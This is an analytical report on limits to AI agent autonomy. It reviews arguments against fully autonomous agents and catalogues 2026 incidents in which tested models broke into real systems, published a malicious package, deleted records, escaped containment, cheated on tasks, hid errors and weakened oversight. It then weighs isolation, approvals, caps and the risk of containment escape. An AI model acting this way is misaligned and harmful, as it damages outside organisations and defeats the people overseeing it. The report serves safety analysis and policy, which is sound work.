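*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, 2025) ranks agents by how much of a program the model controls, and opposes building any at the highest level. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, then selects tools, then decides whether to continue. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

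Mitchell and colleagues examined how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits grow with autonomy, because a more independent agent can help with more tasks. But risks to privacy, safety and security also grow, and they are greatest at the highest level of autonomy, where an agent writes its own code. At lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create a breach they didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that requires the highest level.

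The argument for limiting agent autonomy also draws on nuclear false alarms. In 1980, American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the alarm ended only because people compared different warning systems.

Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could correct for human error and irrationality, and that AGI will need it to solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over AGI as well. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy.

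A more practical reply is that the definition of full autonomy is unclear. Coding agents write and run new code every day, yet *Defining AI Agents* repeats a claim that no fully autonomous agents are in operation. If a closed environment counts as a predefined constraint, most of these agents are only semi-autonomous and the rule allows them. If it doesn't, the rule would ban one of the most useful kinds of AI. The first reading seems closer to what Mitchell and colleagues intend. It makes the quality of the constraints the main issue, because an agent that escapes its closed environment becomes fully autonomous.

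The calculator example is also a partial reply, because giving up control increases risk much more when an agent has powerful tools. A rule about autonomy alone will therefore be too strict for some agents and too lax for others. In the missile alarm case, people caught the error because they had a second source of information. The case supports keeping a human involved only when that person can check an agent's work against something other than the agent's own summary.

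### What agents did in 2026

#### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September, a longer Anthropic study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth case from January. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

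In each test, a model had to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text. The instructions did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack. They also stated that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open by mistake.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all of them scanners run by security companies. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

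The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, but Anthropic doubts that this was an honest mistake. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also reran the moment just before the model committed to the plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then admitted that the internet might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

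Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised because the company's name resembled the fictional target's. It made this mistake in four runs, in which it downloaded user data and deleted records. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

In the third case, an internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into other people's accounts. It stopped when it realised its error. But when Anthropic reran parts of the incident, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped only by chance. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

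Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, which fits Arthur's view that the model is rarely to blame. In September it revised that account and also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. The two explanations are compatible, because the open connection made the break-ins possible and the models' behaviour turned a configuration error into an attack. A company that fixes only the connection will still have a reckless model when something else fails.

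Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar incident that involved no configuration error. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

#### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments and broke into Hugging Face and the cloud-computing company Modal, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that much of the blame fell on small operational mistakes and on hard or impossible tasks that led agents to cheat. The cheating resembles reward hacking, so this case is closer to consistent pursuit of a wrong goal than Anthropic's cases are.

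In June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached non-public files as well as public ones. In September the prime minister said officials did not believe it had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). This looks like reckless pursuit of an ordinary assignment. Full isolation would have made the research impossible, and a list of permitted sites might well have included the portal. The agent needed a limit on what it could do there, such as being able to download only public files.

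The strangest case involved a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on it, which the company had not disclosed. The agents' purpose is less clear in this case, but so many posts in one place are unlikely to be random error. Read-only web access would have prevented all of the posts.

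OpenAI then began to publish incidents regularly. In the first six reports under its new scheme, unreleased models hid errors, misused login details or moved files online (Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). By 16 October the list had 19 cases. The last four involved financial, medical and government data, and OpenAI rated two of the new cases critical but took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A few agents have also weakened the oversight they worked under, which is a good reason to keep limits where an agent can't change them.

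Meta and Google have confirmed that their models, too, entered real companies' systems during tests.

#### Which limits would have worked

| Incident | What it most resembles | Limits that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Reckless pursuit of the assigned task | Isolation, or approval before publishing |
| Opus 4.7 attacks the wrong company | A consistent mistake about permission, pursued recklessly | Isolation, or a network that blocks everything but the target |
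| Research model enters outside accounts | Reckless pursuit, with an outcome that varied between reruns | Isolation |
| Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | Reckless pursuit after it tried to stop | Isolation, or a working way to end the task |
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face and Modal | A wrong aim, getting a good score | Stronger isolation |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | Probably reckless pursuit of the assigned task | Permission to fetch public files only |
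| OpenAI's agents fill a wiki | Unclear, but too repetitive for random error | Read-only web access, or a cap on posts |
| OpenAI's first six reports | Mixed | Narrower login details, and approval before moving files online |
| Meta's and Google's models enter companies' systems | Probably reckless pursuit of a test task | Isolation |

A cap of 1,000 actions would also have ended the run in time in the first case. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within its first 70 actions, but took about 1,400 to publish a malicious package that outside machines installed. The run did have a time limit, but it was so long that the model was preparing another malicious package when it was cut off.

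A warning given during a long run can wear off within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its task just before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when it took three more turns after the reminder. An operator who relies on warnings would have to repeat them constantly, which isn't necessary with a blocked connection.

Few of these incidents look like random error, so comparing several runs would probably not have exposed many of them. For example, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in all four runs.

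But the public record is not a fair sample of how agents fail. Companies searched for break-ins, while an agent that ruins a spreadsheet in a closed environment is less likely to become public because there is no outside victim to notify. Anthropic's tests also instructed the models to attack something. In the catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 of the 24 cases from public sources came from Anthropic's own documents, probably more because of how much Anthropic discloses than because of how its agents compare with others. The incidents show that reckless pursuit of a task is a real danger, but not that it is more common than senseless error.

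### What the limits cost

Limits on autonomy most obviously make agents less useful. If an agent stops for approval at eleven at night and its user is asleep, it does nothing more until morning. In the first stage of Utah's pilot, a doctor still has to be involved in every prescription, although the system is meant to relieve a shortage of doctors' time.

Frequent requests can also make approval worthless. Feng and colleagues treat meaningless approvals as an open problem for designers. Suppose an agent asks permission 200 times a day, and its user reads 5% of the requests and accepts the rest. Even if the user recognises every harmful request they read, 95% of harmful requests will get through.

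Now suppose the software asks only about the four actions a day that can't be undone, and the user reads 90% of those requests. If the software identifies every harmful action as irreversible, 10% of them get through. If it misses one in ten of them, 19% do. Asking less often can therefore make an agent safer as well as more useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets conditions for human operators and holds that someone who can't meet them should not count as oversight.

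Commercial pressure works against all of these limits. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that make purchases on their own. OpenAI launched such agents, called Dots, in September 2026, and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. They can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. They compete with Meta's agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within about six weeks.

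Some limits remain profitable under this kind of competition, since customers don't want an agent that empties their bank account. But a company may lose customers if its agent asks for approval more often than a rival's, especially when the approvals protect someone other than the user.

### Rules on agents

Utah's pilots are among the few public rules that directly set an agent's level of autonomy. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. Each company must submit a safety plan, and Nolla Health reports to the state monthly. But Utah can waive only its own law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the acne system is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether federal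 law lets an AI prescribe at all.

Most of the other 2025 and 2026 rules that affect agents govern what companies must assess or report, not what agents may do. Those duties also have gaps. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) in September that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki posts. Johnston wanted lawmakers to expand those laws because OpenAI's disclosure scheme is voluntary. The White House task force's reporting order of 9 October partly fills this gap.

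A reporting rule helps only after an agent has acted. Feng and colleagues propose an earlier check, in which an independent body would certify how autonomously an agent behaves. A hospital or a power company could then refuse any agent certified above a certain level. The certifying body would need to test agents under realistic conditions, since Anthropic's own pre-release checks did not reveal that its models would behave as they did.

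### How long the limits would hold

Combining several limits is most useful when they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose one test in 100 has an open connection by mistake, and a model given one does serious harm 80% of the time, roughly Mythos 5's rate when Anthropic recreated its incident. Harm would then occur in 0.8% of tests. Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time, a rate that would lower the figure to 0.3%. Properly isolating more environments and training a less reckless model would each help, even without the other.

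That calculation fails once a model can open the connection itself. In Anthropic's cases the gap in isolation was accidental, but OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. A model that is willing and able to escape may defeat isolation in most tests rather than one in 100. The better models become at hacking, the less a developer can treat isolation and good behaviour as separate layers of protection.

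Other limits weaken in different ways. An approver can judge a request to delete a file, but may not understand one step in a plan that would take a person months to follow. A ten-hour time cap allows more harm as agents work faster, so caps on spending or on the number of actions will probably stay useful for longer. Widening an agent's authority in stages depends on early behaviour predicting later behaviour, but a system seeking more authority could behave well for 600 patients to get it.

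All of these limits would be weak against a superintelligence. Complete isolation might hold longest, but people would build such a system to use its answers, and each answer would give it a way to influence them. Limits on autonomy, like restrictions on capabilities, therefore reduce *p*₁ much more than *p*₂.

Limits on agent autonomy could still leave more time for safety work on superintelligence if developers applied them to AI research. In one of the models Jaffe and Sherburn tried, progress is much less likely to reinforce itself while people remain part of the research process. A rule that people must approve each large training run and read the results behind it would keep people involved. It would also slow companies down, and a company that accepted the rule alone could fall behind, so it would probably have to be a law or an agreement among developers.

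Restrictions on ordinary agents would gain less time, because requiring an agent to ask before spending money doesn't slow the training of its successor. But they would let researchers study more failures that harm no one. A funder could pay for tests in which models try to escape from closed environments and for experiments on how often users read what they approve. Both would show how far developers can rely on these limits before stronger agents test them.
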